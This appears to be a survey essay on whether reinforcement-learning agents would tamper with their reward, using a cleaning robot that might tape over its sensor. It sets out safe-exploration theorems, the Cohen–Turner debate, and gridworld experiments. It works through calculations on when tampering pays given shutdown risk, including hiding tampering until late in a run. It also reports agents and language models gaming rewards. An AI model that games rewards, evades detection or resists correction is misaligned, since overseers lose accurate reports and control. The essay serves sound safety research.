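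Here w_E is the probability the agent initially gives to a "hell" world, which is identical to the real one until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. If w_E is one in 1,000, the guarantee is empty at β = 0.95. It is 90 per cent at β = 0.9999 and 99 per cent at β = 0.99999.

The proof is close to a mirror image of the one for the Try Everything Lemma, whose rival world leads to heaven. Until E happens, the hell world agrees with everything the agent observes, so experience never makes it less probable relative to the real one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the hell world in its set, where any plan that causes E is worth 0. (Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall quite to 0, so the robot would need a small positive reward for a dirty floor.)

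The designer doesn't have to describe E, so the theorem covers catastrophes that nobody thought of. It also covers harmless novelties, so the agent avoids those too unless the mentor tries them first.

The agent doesn't just copy the mentor, though. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step, where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. The agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however high β is. The main drawback is that, according to Cohen and Hutter, the agent is computationally tractable only with a very simple class of world-models.

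### Delegating a step

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) obtained explicit rates by restricting the problem. The agent knows the reward of every state and has N hypotheses, one of them true, about where actions lead and how an advisor behaves. It uses posterior sampling, but before each action it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still plausible. If so, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it lets the advisor choose.

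The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state it must take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some ε. The first condition makes the check reliable, and the second lets the agent do better than an advisor who is usually mediocre.

The agent's total regret grows at most as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations at most as H^(1/4), where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. Making H 10,000 times larger therefore multiplies the regret bound by 1,000 and the delegation bound by 10, so the bound on regret per step falls to a tenth. Both bounds also grow roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of possible worlds, so the method doesn't suit an agent that considers millions of them.

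### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, handle situations that never repeat exactly by assuming that advice carries over between similar ones. If the robot in situation x does what the mentor would do in situation x′, it loses at most L times the distance between the two situations.

In this model, every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at the step when it is taken. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities over T steps, and its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own.

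Similarity alone isn't enough for a guarantee. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help shrinks to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1, meaning the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. Suppose situations are points on a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and each section has its own correct action. With L = 1, a wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has no information about at least 9,000 of the sections and guesses wrongly on about 450,000 steps, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

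The solution is to assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn under ordinary conditions. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It occasionally asks the mentor for help at random and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers, which keeps mistakes rare. It also asks before taking an action if the current situation is too different from every situation in which the mentor recommended that action, which keeps each mistake small.

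If n numbers describe a situation, then apart from logarithms and constants,

regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), and questions are at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

As the run gets longer, the total chance of a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question. But the bound on that share falls much more slowly when the number of dimensions, n, is larger. Halving it takes a run 64 times longer with n = 1 and about 4 trillion times longer with n = 10. A useful description of a camera image needs far more than ten numbers.

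That work left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in a world with traps and no resets. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved that any algorithm with a general guarantee against catastrophe, in the sense of the earlier model, also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Regret is at most of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question again goes to zero. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and acts independently, so regret includes all the reward lost through early mistakes. Kosoy's bound also includes all of this lost reward, but it applies only to a finite set of states.

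### What the mentor passes on

These guarantees depend on the quality of the mentor. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. Cohen and colleagues add a reason for having the mentor act rather than veto the agent's proposals. In a complex environment, some dangerous sequences of actions are so elaborate that a mentor would never carry them out, but might not recognise them as dangerous if an agent proposed them.

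A mentor's habits also limit what the agent discovers. If the owner never opens the unmarked door, the pessimistic agent probably won't either, and an agent that learns only from the owner's answers has no reason to open it.

Now suppose that covering the sensor works and that the owner would never do it. The methods differ sharply:

- Mentee may cover the sensor without asking. It does so whenever it expects covering the sensor to pay, and it treats that as earning reward, not as exploring, so the mentor isn't involved.
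- Cohen and Hutter's agent probably leaves the sensor alone, because "the robot covers its sensor" is an event without precedent. This holds even if the robot is nearly certain that the text is right, as long as β is high enough to keep the hell world in the set.
- Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover the case. If the known rewards are sensor readings, covering the sensor is the optimal action in the long run, and an advisor who never does it fails the second condition.
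- The learners that ask for help never see a reward. They learn from states, their own actions and the mentor's answers, so a number from a sensor can't tempt them.

The last of these protections is the most direct, but it means the agent doesn't learn from reward at all. Such an agent can't use the sensor even where it is accurate, and it has no way to know when it could do better than the mentor.

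These protections can fail if the mentor uses the shortcut. Suppose the owner takes control and tapes over the lens while painting the ceiling. The robot then receives a reward of 1 at every step, which rules out the world where covering the sensor leads to hell. Cohen and Hutter's theorem no longer protects against covering the sensor, and the agent now has evidence that doing so yields high reward. An agent that imitates the owner could learn to tape over the lens in similar situations. Neither agent can tell that the owner covered the lens for a good reason that no longer applies.

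### When the reward itself is wrong

Everitt and colleagues measure regret in intended reward. They proved that if every corruption is possible, no agent can be sure of doing well, even one that knows its reward may be wrong. For example, a house robot might get the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its reward sensor. It could suspect the shower and bake cakes instead, but it can't tell whether the reward for cakes is the corrupt one.

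Making the problem much easier isn't enough to prevent large losses. Even if the agent can go anywhere and stay there, high rewards are plentiful, and at most two states are corrupt, Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent that maximises observed reward can still lose 1 − 1/n per step in the worst case, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 20 such states, that is 0.95 out of a possible 1. The same is true of almost any agent that maximises expected intended reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence. After visiting every state, it settles on the one that looks best, but its observations can't rule out that this state is corrupt. Similarly, a robot that aims for clean floors can't tell whether they are clean if its only source of information about them is a covered sensor.

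The trouble is that an ordinary agent learns about the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so no other observation can contradict an inflated reward. If the robot could also learn about the covered sensor from elsewhere, it could check. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn all the intended rewards if, for every state, it can receive information about that state's reward

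- from at least one place that the designer knows to be uncorrupted, or
- from more than 2q places, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt ones.

The second condition works by majority vote. If at most three places distort what the robot hears, and the robot hears the owner's opinion of covered sensors in seven places, at least four of those reports are accurate. Under either condition, an agent that maximises expected intended reward has sublinear regret.

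Everitt and colleagues think stories about human behaviour, or careful human evaluations in a laboratory, could meet these conditions. Watching a person act may not, because it mostly gives information about nearby states. The theorem deals with errors that depend on where the agent is when it receives the information. It doesn't help when an owner is wrong about covered sensors, because the owner will be wrong in all seven places.

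The proof assumes that there are no traps, and its agent explores by random walk. For a house with 20 states, four actions and a diameter of 10, the bound on the learning time is about 350 quadrillion steps, and the robot would cover its sensor many times while exploring. But a robot with a trustworthy source could learn what a covered sensor is worth without covering it.

### Choosing at random among good options

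When no independent evidence is available, the agent can at least avoid maximising observed reward. Quantilisation, which Everitt and colleagues took from work by Jessica Taylor, means choosing at random among options that are good enough. In the simplest version, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. If a corrupt state gives the top reward, a maximiser always ends up in it, while a quantiliser does so only if it happens to pick that state.

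Suppose that at most q of the S states are corrupt and high rewards are plentiful, so that, for example, at least half the states have a reward of 0.5 or more. With the best choice of δ, the average regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/S))².

If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, this is about 0.06. The agent has to choose randomly among states rather than actions, because if most actions lead to the corrupt state, an agent that picks random actions will usually end up there.

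Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 but an intended reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles gave a genuine reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. The experiment compared quantilisers with two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state. One version took random actions 10 per cent of the time, and the other, called "softmax", picked actions with higher estimated values more often. The table gives the average intended reward per step over 100 runs of a million steps.

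| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning's observed reward was about 0.92 in every case, so it would have seemed to be doing well by that measure alone. Choosing uniformly at random among the corrupt tile and the goal tiles would give an intended reward of 0.45, 0.60 or 0.72, which is close to most of the quantilisers' results. With a single goal tile, quantilisers with higher thresholds did much worse. Results also varied widely between runs, since an agent that picks the corrupt tile gets almost no intended reward.

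Quantilisation therefore depends on uncorrupted options outnumbering corrupt ones. In the boat race where the agent circled a lagoon, circling scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, so a slightly lower target would have included many ways of winning among the candidates. By contrast, if the door leads to nothing and δ is 0.5, the cleaning robot's only candidates are cleaning and covering its sensor, so it has a 50 per cent chance of covering the sensor for good. Its expected intended reward is then 0.3 per step, compared with 0 for a maximiser and 0.6 for a robot that just cleans.

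A quantiliser also has to learn how much reward every option gives before it can choose. The simple version does this by visiting every state, so the robot would cover its sensor and open the door at least once. If the tape is permanent, the robot can no longer choose to leave its sensor uncovered.

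## Arguments over whether a foresighted agent would test a reward shortcut

An algorithm that explores by visiting every state will cover the sensor at least once. An agent that plans ahead can instead predict where each course of action would lead, and cover the sensor only if it expects to gain something. That expectation depends on what the agent wants and what it thinks its reward measures, and researchers disagree about both.

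### A box, a camera and two hypotheses

The most developed argument that a foresighted agent would test a reward shortcut comes from Cohen and colleagues' 2022 paper on agents that intervene in the provision of reward. To make the designer's job as easy as possible, they imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 measuring, without error, how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the reward.

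In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two hypotheses such an agent could form. Under the "distal" hypothesis, reward equals the number on the box, and under the "proximal" hypothesis, it equals the number the camera sees. If nothing has come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so both hypotheses fit the agent's whole history equally well. Cohen and colleagues call this a "fundamental ambiguity" in the data about the agent's goal.

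The agent can test which hypothesis is right by writing a 1 on a sheet of paper and holding it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.5. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.5, and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, because the reward depends on the camera's image. An agent that wants reward then has a reason to control what the camera sees and no reason to improve the world. Cohen thinks a capable enough agent would go on to take over the world so that nobody could ever remove the paper.

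The cleaning robot's history is ambiguous in the same way, because its rewards fit both the hypothesis that clean floors produce reward and the hypothesis that "clean" sensor readings do. Covering the sensor would test which is right, as the paper test does.

One of the podcast's hosts suggested holding paper in front of the camera a few times during training, to show the agent that this doesn't count. Cohen replied that the trainers would need some signal for "ignore this reward", such as a button. The data would then still fit a slightly longer proximal hypothesis, that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. With enough such exercises, the proximal hypothesis might become so complicated that the agent would disregard it. Cohen said he would like someone to find out whether that could work.

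### What the argument assumes

Cohen defends the paper's six assumptions one by one in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Four of them are enough to get an agent to run the test:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about its environment, including hypotheses about where reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, weighing the costs and benefits of learning.
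3. It has no strong initial bias against the proximal hypothesis.
4. It can run an experiment that separates the hypotheses, and the experiment costs little under either of them.

The other two assumptions concern whether a way to seize control of the reward exists and whether the agent could outwit people who tried to stop it. The robot could cover its sensor for a step even if both were false, so the argument that an agent would test a shortcut requires fewer assumptions than the argument that the result would be catastrophic.

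Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for some agents. For a program that has only ever seen chess positions, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory in which a computer on some planet simulates chess. But an agent that works in the real world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity. He also expects developers to build agents on pretrained models of the world, which would make the hypothesis even easier to represent. Although he deliberately leans towards optimism in the essay, he gives only a 10 per cent chance that the assumption fails for at least three quarters of the very advanced agents whose developers aren't trying to avoid the problem. That figure is his personal judgement.

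The second assumption does not hold for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. Whether the fourth holds depends on how far ahead the agent looks and what it could lose.

### What one test is worth

Suppose the robot has 100 steps left and aims to maximize its observed reward. Cleaning yields 0.6 per step. The robot assigns a 10 per cent probability to the text being right, in which case covering the sensor yields 1 per step. Otherwise covering it yields nothing, and a single try is enough to find out which is true.

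value of always cleaning = 100 × 0.6 = 60

value of testing once = 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (0 + 99 × 0.6) ≈ 63.5

The test has an expected gain of about 3.5. Nine times in ten the robot wastes one step and loses 0.6, and one time in ten it gains 40. If the robot assigns probability p that the text is right, the expected gain is 40p − 0.6(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.6/40.6, or about 1.5 per cent. So a robot that was 98 per cent sure the text was wrong should still try covering its sensor.

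Now suppose there is a probability q that the owner notices the test and switches the robot off for good. If a robot that is switched off gets nothing, testing is worth 63.5 × (1 − q). This is less than 60 once q exceeds about 5.5 per cent, so the robot would then do better not to test.

| Steps left | Credence needed for a risk-free test | Expected gain at 10% credence | Highest acceptable shutdown risk at 10% credence |
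|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | −0.1 | none |
| 20 | 7% | 0.3 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 3.5 | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.15% | 39.5 | 6.2% |

As the number of remaining steps grows, the cost of one wasted step becomes trivial. This is why Cohen says that a myopic agent, one that cares only about its next few rewards, escapes the argument. The risk of shutdown doesn't become trivial in the same way, because a robot with a longer future also has more to lose. At 10 per cent credence the acceptable risk never rises above 6.25 per cent, however long the robot expects to run. (A robot that was certain of the text would accept a risk of up to 40 per cent.)

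So the fourth assumption has to cover future reward as well as the reward lost during the experiment itself. This fits Cohen's view in the interview, where he says that people would switch off an agent that did anything alarming short of taking over the world, so such behaviour would be a poor way to get reward. He has in mind tests that nobody notices or that nobody can punish.

The same reasoning can lead a planner to wait. Suppose the robot already knows the shortcut works, and each step with a covered sensor has a 2 per cent chance of being its last. Its best plan for 100 steps is to clean for the first 74, during which its owner would see nothing wrong, and cover the sensor for the final 26, when it has little future reward left to lose.

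UCB1's formula, by contrast, has no term for what happens after an action, so a robot running UCB1 would cover its sensor even if shutdown were certain. To prevent this, the designer would have to change the algorithm or take the tape away. With a planner, changing what the robot expects is enough, but this protection lasts only as long as the robot predicts that someone would catch it.

### Turner's reply

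These calculations assume that the robot wants observed reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner disputes both that assumption and the use of convergence theorems to support it.

His example of such a theorem is about value iteration, a method that keeps a table of estimated values and repeatedly updates each state's value from those of its neighbours. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world would be enormously rewarding. Its high value spreads back through the table, one state at a time, until the best action from wherever the agent is is to go and get the drug. If people learned this way, they would all become addicts. Not everyone does, because a real learner hasn't tried everything and doesn't update every state until the values stop changing.

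Turner is right that the theorems don't apply, but an agent may still try the shortcut for other reasons. Cohen's planner, for example, doesn't depend on convergence. It covers the sensor because it has calculated that doing so is worth one time step.

The part of Turner's essay that does answer Cohen is about what the agent values. Suppose training has left the robot caring about clean floors, so that it counts intended reward. Cleaning for 100 steps is still worth 60. A test costs 0.6 at once, whether or not the text is right. If the text is right, and a single rewarding test would turn the robot into one that covers its sensor forever, the robot loses the whole 60. At 10 per cent credence, the expected cost of a test is

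0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 6.5.

One reward would rarely change a trained network that much, but testing would leave the robot 0.6 worse off even if it had no effect on the robot's values. The size of the loss depends on the robot's beliefs. As a robot grows more confident in the text, it becomes more eager to test if it wants reward, and less eager if it wants clean floors and fears for its values.

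One objection to expecting the second robot is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for leaving descendants but produced people who mostly care about other things.

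Cohen told Hear This Idea that the comparison with evolution is weak. Evolution is slow and selects instincts only through the lives organisms actually lead, so it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can also train on simulated situations, and so correct a habit that would miss reward in a situation the agent hasn't met. This weakens Turner's argument as applied to agents that train in simulation. If the robot's model includes covering the sensor and correctly predicts the resulting reward, training can favour that action before the robot has tried it.

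Turner's argument also depends on timing, because it relies on foresight and settled values, which an agent still exploring at random lacks. An agent that presses the reward button by accident early in training might well learn to keep pressing it, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

### Exploring only where the agent wants to

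Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would learn the way brains do, defended a narrower version in the discussion of Turner's essay. He would claim only that a class of agents that plan with a model of the world won't necessarily try to maximise reward.

Byrnes observes that complete exploration would include dropping an anvil on one's own head. Nobody would build an agent that had to do this, so a sensible design lets the agent use foresight to explore only where it wants to. Such an agent can also decide against trying addictive drugs.

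In his account, reward and task completion go together in the agent's first few experiences. The agent may come to want task completion, reward, or both, and he thinks it is hard to predict which. If it comes mostly to want task completion, and by then it is fairly intelligent, understands its situation and can control what it does, it may deliberately avoid situations where the two don't go together, because it expects that they would change what it wants. The agent can then go on valuing something that doesn't perfectly match reward, since it never collects the data that would change its values.

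An agent that can protect its values from a drug can also protect them from its designers, and Byrnes is unhappy that agents might lock in their values before those values are right.

Wanting to keep its values does not always give an agent reason to avoid a reward shortcut. Suppose the manufacturer trains many robots, compares their total scores and scraps the lowest scorers. A robot that values clean floors should then cover its sensor when its score is at stake, so that it survives to clean later. If training instead adjusts the robot's habits after every reward, covering the sensor would corrupt its values, so it should refuse. Byrnes is discussing the second kind of training, in which the agent learns throughout its life, and he accepts that the first kind can lead an agent to take the shortcut.

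Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI systems from human feedback, raised two objections. He expects "choose whatever leads to reward" to outperform "try to complete the task" in any system that understands the world well, so training should favour the reward-seeking strategy over time. He also doubts that incomplete exploration can keep an agent focused on the task unless reward matches the task perfectly in practice, which he calls an extremely strong condition. Another participant added that small mismatches may be everywhere. For instance, an agent trained with human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out what the person will rate most highly.

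Although the robot can avoid the cupboard, it can't avoid every rug. Suppose that pushing some dust under rugs raises its observed reward from 0.60 to 0.65 per step. A robot that follows the reward closely then earns 5 more over 100 steps than one that cleans honestly, and training strengthens whatever produced the extra reward. Byrnes replied that other features of training, such as a penalty on complicated solutions, may favour the honest policy even if it earns slightly less.

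The rug example partly supports Christiano, since it shows that the robot's goals are likely to drift away from what the owner wanted. But training might only be strengthening a habit of pushing dust under rugs, and that habit need not lead the robot to tape over its sensor. For that to happen, training would have to strengthen something more general, such as a tendency to look for whatever raises the reward.

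Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory and AI safety, suggested how this might happen. In his example, an agent can see its reward as one of its inputs. It considers whether it should try to increase this number and concludes that it shouldn't. A small change to the network that made the opposite conclusion more likely would increase expected reward, so training pushes in that direction. With policy gradient methods, though, this push exists only if the agent sometimes reaches the opposite conclusion and acts on it, so the result still depends on exploration.

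Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, raised another objection. He expects that advanced agents will need creative exploration, because useful rewards are too rare to find through small variations on what an agent already does. Such an agent could think of a shortcut it had never encountered, which makes Turner's advice about keeping the button out of reach harder to follow. This is less of a problem for Byrnes's version, in which the agent may think of covering its sensor and decide against it. But if a designer adds creative exploration as a separate component that proposes and carries out plans regardless of the agent's values, the agent could try a shortcut that its values oppose.

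### Does doing well require modelling reward?

Cohen's reply concerns tasks that an agent can't do well unless it learns from reward as it goes. Suppose an agent faces a series of unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to spend its first few attempts finding out what scores points, then use what it learned. One critic answered that people do this by adjusting their expectations about what counts as success to each game. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen replies that if the score is the measure of success, "find out what causes success and do it" is the same strategy as "find out what causes reward and do it". An agent that learned this strategy for games would at least consider it elsewhere, and would find that it works there too.

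Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, gives a smaller example in which a policy gradient method trains a network to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no memory learns to pull left. If someone then swaps the levers, it keeps pulling left and needs a lot of new training to change. If the network instead has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and trains on many such swaps, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times after a swap and then switches, without any update to its weights. Training of the kind Turner's essay covers has then produced a network that uses reward to decide what to do.

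Turner's restriction to policy gradient methods therefore describes only the training algorithm, and the network it produces may work quite differently.

Cohen also argues that people's general lack of interest in maximising dopamine is weak evidence, because many human desires are inborn. His example is that most people find it repellent to keep chewing food and spitting it out when they are full, even though this would still be pleasurable. If the aversion to such tricks is innate, an artificial agent that learned everything from reward wouldn't have it. A reader replied that Cohen had misread his opponents, who do assume people are born with fixed reward circuits and also learn by prediction.

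The same reader's more important point was that an agent can think of a hypothesis without wanting to test it. A monk may know that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation and refuse it for exactly that reason, because he expects that it would redirect his life towards the drug. Similarly, an agent could completely satisfy Cohen's first assumption and still not cover its sensor.

Cohen answered that he doesn't need to know an agent's deepest motive. His argument applies to any agent that refines its idea of success according to the reward it observes and then pursues success, even if its motive is that it likes games. That answer is fair for an agent that treats every reward as evidence about its goal. But someone learning a new game can watch the score closely to work out the rules and have no wish to edit the scoreboard, because they already know that an edited score isn't a win.

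Cohen would describe such a player as having a very strong bias against the proximal hypothesis. He told Hear This Idea that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent. Much of the dispute therefore concerns his third assumption. Turner and Byrnes describe agents that have settled on a goal by the time they understand the shortcut, whereas Cohen describes an agent that is still trying to find out what its goal is. He thinks an agent that settled early would be too dogmatic to be very capable. The video games show that capable agents must keep learning how to succeed, but not that they must stay open to every possible account of what success is.

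### Judging plans by the current reward function

A designer could try to build in the attitude that Turner expects training to produce. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies when an agent has a reason to tamper with the process that produces its reward. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function, which turns information into a reward, from tampering with that information.

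An agent could avoid the first problem by judging plans with its current reward function. It would use its model of the world to predict where a plan leads, then score that future with the current function. It would ignore whatever reward a changed function would produce later, so it would gain nothing by rewriting the function.

For example, the robot might find a settings file and spend one step changing it so that every later reward is 1. It could then sit idle for 99 steps while the floor stayed dirty.

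| Plan for 100 steps | Scored by the reward it would receive | Current function applied to sensor readings | Current function applied to the floor itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cleaning | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Rewrite the function, then sit idle | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover the sensor | 100, if the text is right | 100, if the text is right | 0 |

If the robot judges plans by its current function, it has no reason to edit the file, because its sensor would still report a dirty floor. But if that function takes sensor readings as its input, the robot would still cover the sensor, since a covered sensor reports a clean floor. To prevent this, the function has to score the state of the floor as the robot's model represents it.

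Cohen objects that a designer can't do this in general, because the solution to input tampering offered by Everitt and colleagues requires a known environment, and nobody can write down an accurate model of the real world. If the robot has to learn from rewards what a clean floor is, it again has to choose between "the floor is clean" and "the sensor reads clean". He also thinks that tampering with the reward function is an imaginary problem for agents that plan with a model. If the designer gives such an agent its reward function, the agent doesn't need to model the function as something in the world that it could change.

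His objection is persuasive for an agent that must learn everything about its goal from a reward channel. It is weaker for the robot in an ordinary house, where a designer might be able to define a clean floor well enough from other sources, such as labelled photographs. The robot's estimate of the floor could still be wrong, and a planner would have some reason to seek out situations where it overestimated how clean the floor was.

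An agent of this kind may also resist correction. If it foresees that a new reward function would change its later behaviour, it has the same reason to stop the owner from installing one that Byrnes's agent has to avoid drugs. A designer can remove that reason by making the agent plan as though its reward function will never change, but the agent will then be unprepared when the function does change.

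Cohen discusses another way to remove the incentive to test. Suppose the agent stops receiving rewards and knows it, but still tries to maximise the reward it would have received. No experiment can separate the hypotheses, so the agent has no reason to run one. It keeps some belief in each hypothesis and does what is best on average.

The robot may still cover its sensor. Suppose it assigns 10 per cent probability to "reward tracks the sensor" and 90 per cent to "reward tracks the floor", and it can tape over the lens in one step and clean for the other 99. This plan is worth 100 under the first hypothesis and 59.4 under the second, or about 63.5 on average, compared with 60 for cleaning alone. The figures for the test are the same. The robot tapes over the lens in case reward tracks the sensor, then goes on cleaning, which is much better for the owner than testing and then stopping work.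 In Cohen's version, the agent puts a 1 in front of the camera, devotes vast resources to protecting it and also tries to improve the world.

He finds an earlier proposal by Everitt (2018) more promising. In it, the agent estimates the rewards it would have seen under a policy known to be safe, and infers its goal only from those estimates. Since the safe policy never covers the sensor, the agent could learn nothing about its goal by covering it.

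### What pretraining changes

Turner's original argument relied partly on the order in which an agent learns things. Reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. An agent that doesn't yet know about reward can't think about seeking it, so early training strengthens thoughts about other things, such as trash or floors. By the time the agent understands reward, it has already formed its values.

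Turner has since withdrawn this part for language models. In a 2025 note, he writes that he hadn't understood in 2022 that pretraining on text would allow thoughts about reward at the very start of reinforcement learning, and that training from human feedback may well reinforce them. A cleaning robot that runs on a language model is trained on text about sensors before it cleans any floors, so when reinforcement learning begins, the thought "this will make the sensor read clean" is as available to it as "this will make the floor clean".

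In a later follow-up, Turner gives further reasons for thinking that reward-seeking is more likely than he thought in 2022. Models may have learned from their training text that clever AI systems always seek reward, and may behave accordingly. It would also be easy to make a language model put reward first, perhaps just by telling it to. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning alone will not produce a reward-seeker. He says a system would prove him wrong if it chose reward without task completion over task completion without reward in more than 70 per cent of varied cases, tried to influence the reward signal itself, and had learned this behaviour without instructions or examples.

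In the follow-up, Turner also distinguishes an agent that seeks the reward signal for its own sake from one that finds an unintended way to satisfy the task as written, such as a program that stores the expected answers to its tests. He says his argument was only ever about the first. Both count as reward shortcuts in the sense used here. A robot might push dust under the rug without any thought of reward, and Turner's argument gives no reason to think it would decline to test that shortcut.

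It is also unclear how much the distinction matters after training. A deployed system that receives no reward has no signal to seize, and a reward-seeker might then behave strangely. But some researchers expect future systems to keep learning from reward after deployment. Those systems would continue to have something to gain from tampering, which would make securing the reward channel much more important.

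### Where the positions part

The three questions about the sensor separate these positions fairly well.

| Position | Does the algorithm force a test? | Would the agent plan one? | Would its goals make it decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | The argument doesn't need this | Yes, if testing is cheap, including the risk of shutdown | No, because it is still learning what its goal is |
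| Turner | No, because real agents don't try everything | Not if it foresees the effect on its values | Yes, for most goals |
| Byrnes | Not if the agent controls its own exploration | Only if it came to want reward | Yes, if it came to want the task |
| Christiano | The argument doesn't need this | Increasingly, as training favours policies that aim at reward | Less and less |
| Agent that judges by its current reward function | Only if the designer adds forced exploration | Not to rewrite the function, but yes to cover the sensor if the function reads the sensor | Only if the function scores the floor itself |

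Turner's and Byrnes's arguments hold only if the agent has formed its values before it meets the shortcut and those values govern its exploration. Random exploration violates the second condition, and pretraining makes the first harder to meet. Cohen's argument requires that the agent remain uncertain about its goal long after it has become good at its job, and that it think it can test the shortcut safely. Christiano's depends on mismatches between reward and task being common enough, and similar enough to one another, for training to reinforce a general interest in reward.

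Watching the robot may not reveal which account is right, because a reward-seeker that expects its owner to notice tampering will keep cleaning, as will a robot that values clean floors. The owner could tell them apart by varying what the robot believes. If the robot becomes more likely to cover its sensor when it thinks nobody is watching, or when it reads better evidence that covering the sensor increases reward, it is behaving like Cohen's planner. A robot with Turner's values would respond to the better evidence by keeping further away from the tape.

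## Experiments with small agents, animals and people

Researchers have rarely varied what an agent believes about a reward shortcut to see how it responds. In most studies, the agent starts with no information about the shortcut, finds it while exploring, and keeps using it because it yields more reward. These results are good evidence about learning algorithms but weak evidence about agents that plan ahead.

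### Gridworlds with loopholes

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces a set of test environments, none larger than 10 by 10 cells. The agent receives a visible reward, and the researchers also score its behaviour with a hidden performance function that represents the intended reward.

In two of the environments, the visible reward has an obvious loophole. In one, a simplified boat race, the boat is meant to sail clockwise around a track and earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, but it can earn just as much by stepping back and forth on a single arrow tile. In the other, the agent waters tomato plants, which dry out at random, and earns reward for every plant that looks watered. Walking into a bucket changes what the agent sees, as tape over the lens would for the cleaning robot, so all the plants look watered and it gets the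 maximum reward while the tomatoes dry out.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents of the time, A2C (a policy gradient method) and Rainbow (which learns the values of actions), for a million steps each. Neither had any information about the loopholes. Rainbow's share of random actions fell from 100 per cent to 1 per cent over the first 900,000 steps, so it was almost certain to try the bucket whatever the bucket was worth. Both agents ended up going back and forth in the race instead of finishing it, and standing in the bucket instead of watering the plants. The researchers expected this, and they acknowledge that the test can seem unfair, because the agent has no information showing that the bucket isn't a sprinkler system.

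A third environment tests safe exploration. A robot has to cross an island without touching the water, which would break it and end the episode. At every step, the robot receives its distance from the nearest water. Both agents learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning, because neither algorithm used the distance. Further training reinforces whatever earns more reward, so it discourages falls into the water but strengthens the habit of standing in the bucket.

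### The same gridworlds for language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these gridworlds into text. Their prompts showed a language model the grid and the available actions but left out the goal and the rewards, so the model had to work them out. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed proper laps. In the tomato garden, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 points of visible reward but only 3.4 of hidden reward.

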